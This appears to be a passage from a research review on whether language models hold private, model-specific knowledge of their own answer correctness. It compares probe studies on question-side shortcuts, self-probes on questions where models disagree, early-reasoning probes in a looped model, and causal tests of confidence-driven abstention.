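A probe could predict a model's errors without detecting anything about the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that the question alone is often enough to predict whether the answer will be correct. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict many of its errors by recognizing the subject. It can also recognize the form of the question, since guessing gets half of all two-option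 questions right and hardly any open-ended ones.

Incomplete answer keys give a probe another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as an error, and the probe can learn which kinds of question tend to have such gaps.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much the model contributes to a probe's performance by subtracting the performance achievable from the question alone, much as other researchers use a text-only baseline. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question and do worse on new datasets. The subtraction may understate the model's contribution, because it attributes any information available from both the question and the model to the question.

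Xiao and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor had the answer as well as the question, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama). With only the question, the two predicted about equally well, at 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen.

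A model with private access to its own knowledge should have had an advantage, at least in the second test. But those accuracies are close to what you would get by always predicting that Llama would succeed, so the test could have missed a small amount of self-knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the past answers of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a model trained only on Llama's answers. They conclude that estimating confidence is a general skill that models learn from records of which answers were right, and that it doesn't depend on introspection.

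The third objection is that activations may not reveal, even in principle, whether what a model has learned is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something, and that a model recalls a falsehood it has learned in the same way as a fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, summarize the result as showing that the activations behind such errors are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. A probe might therefore detect when a model is making something up, but not when it has learned the wrong birthplace for a singer.

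### Testing the questions on which models differ

Ashuach and colleagues argue that standard tests could not have found private knowledge even if models had it. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear probes to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. The "self-probe" read the model's own activations at the last token of the question. The other probes read a different model's activations on the same question, but still predicted the first model's success.

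They measured the self-probe's lead over the best of the other probes, averaging AUROCs over the layers. The self-probe generally had no lead on the full test sets. Gemma was an exception on the factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, so its lead could have come from representing the questions better in general.

#### How agreement hides private knowledge

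The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If two models agree in this way on 800 of 1,000 questions, a probe that perfectly predicts the second model's success would also be right about the first model on those 800, without any information about the first model.

Now suppose the self-probe and the other probe are each right on 640 of the 800 questions. On the remaining 200, where the models differ, the self-probe is right on 110 and the other probe on 100. The self-probe leads by five percentage points on those 200 questions but by only one point overall, with 750 right against 740. If the second model represents the questions slightly better, and its probe is right on 650 of the 800, the overall lead disappears.

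Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If they had trained only on these disagreements, the two models' results would always have been opposite, so a probe could have succeeded on one model by predicting the other's result and reversing it.

On these questions, the self-probe had a statistically significant lead for all three models on all three factual datasets. On the mathematical problems, it had none. A repeat with the larger Qwen-3-32B added, both as a model to predict and as a source of activations, gave these differences in AUROC:

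| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

With the larger model included, nine of the twelve factual comparisons remained significant.

The study gives the advantage for facts as about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

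share = (AUROC of the self-probe − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% in relative terms, which implies that the best other probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Averaged over layers, then, even the self-probe was only slightly better than guessing on these questions. At the best layer, the lead was 0.081.

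#### What the private signal might be

The lead for facts was close to zero in early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. On MATH, the lead stayed near zero at every depth. Ashuach and colleagues think the lead for facts comes from each model retrieving facts from its own memory. Success in mathematics may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent.

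Much of the remaining signal is familiarity with the subject. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the names and nouns in each question. A probe on what remained retained 54% to 75% of the original advantage over guessing on the factual questions and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K it fell to chance, since a phrase like "savings account" gives little indication of how hard a word problem is.

Choosing only questions on which the models differ also puts the other probes at a disadvantage. If a probe on Llama's activations partly detects whether Llama will succeed, that signal will be wrong about Gemma whenever Gemma fails where Llama succeeds. This may account for some of the self-probe's lead. Activations would still contain information specific to one model, but the lead would overstate how much a model's own activations help. Ashuach and colleagues considered another explanation, that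 the questions are harder, but rejected it because difficulty should have hurt both kinds of probe equally, and the other probes' performance fell more.

The findings limit the claim by Xiao and colleagues that models have almost no private information about their correctness. They support Seo and colleagues' view that much of a probe's performance comes from the question. They are also compatible with the argument about false memories, because the private signal could indicate that the model has recalled something without indicating whether it is true. As Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge, the study is correlational, so it can't show whether a model uses the signal.

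### Reading correctness before the answer

Probes that read only the question can't detect whether the reasoning is going well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin looked for signs of this early in the reasoning. He tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, on artificial logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

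The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But hard questions produce more errors, so the probe could have been detecting difficulty. Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, this time comparing the probe with a combination of token probabilities and facts such as proof length. The probe reached 0.683 and the combination reached 0.681. Using all of them together gave 0.734, but the improvement was too uncertain to count as established.

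Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe gave the right answer a higher score than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 83%. It may be detecting how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when this happened, but only 52% when it didn't. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. The results on school mathematics and on a closely related model were too uncertain to tell whether the signal exists there.

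Kirin then tried to use such signals to improve the answers, choosing a steering direction in seven ways: from the probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three small trained networks. None consistently raised the success rate. One of the trained networks got more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from earlier probes rather than the one that read the first 48 tokens, so these results don't rule out every kind of steering.

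A related probe was useful for deciding which answers to accept. Of the 70% of answers it scored highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when Kirin ranked the answers by features such as length and token probability. But this probe read the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer, and many responses had already stated their conclusion by then. The early probe added nothing measurable once the model had finished four answers and Kirin could check how much they agreed.

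### What would count as a model consulting its own state

A correctness probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model has access to the same information. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning when their probe's score for an intermediate answer passed 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but don't use this information efficiently. However, the researchers supplied the probe, its training labels and the rule for stopping. Kirin cautiously calls the signal "proto-introspection" because nothing in the study shows that the model uses it.

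P(True) is closer to self-assessment because the model itself judges whether its answer is correct. But it does so after rereading the question and answer as text, which another model could do just as well. Xiao and colleagues found that a more knowledgeable model may do it better.

Kirin refers to a stricter standard that Lindsey proposed in 2025, under which a model's report about itself should be accurate and should be caused by the state it describes. Suppose a model answers two equally obscure questions in similar words, one from a fact it has learned and the other by guessing. A second model that reads both answers would have no basis for rating one as more likely to be correct. If the first model gives 90% for the learned fact and 40% for the guess, and such estimates turn out to be calibrated, they draw on information that the second model lacks.

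An intervention would then be needed to show where the estimates come from. If swapping the relevant activations between the two runs also swapped the 90% and 40% estimates, while the questions and answers stayed the same, the stated confidence would depend on the model's internal state. A general drop in the model's confidence would not be enough evidence, since damage to the activations could also cause it.

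Some experiments meet part of this standard. Binder and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own choices better than other models predicted them, but this advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that a model's internal confidence drives its decision to abstain. Activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated confidence score. The two predictions were largely independent, which suggests that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

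That would count as a model acting on its own state, but the same activations distinguished right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict when the model would abstain.
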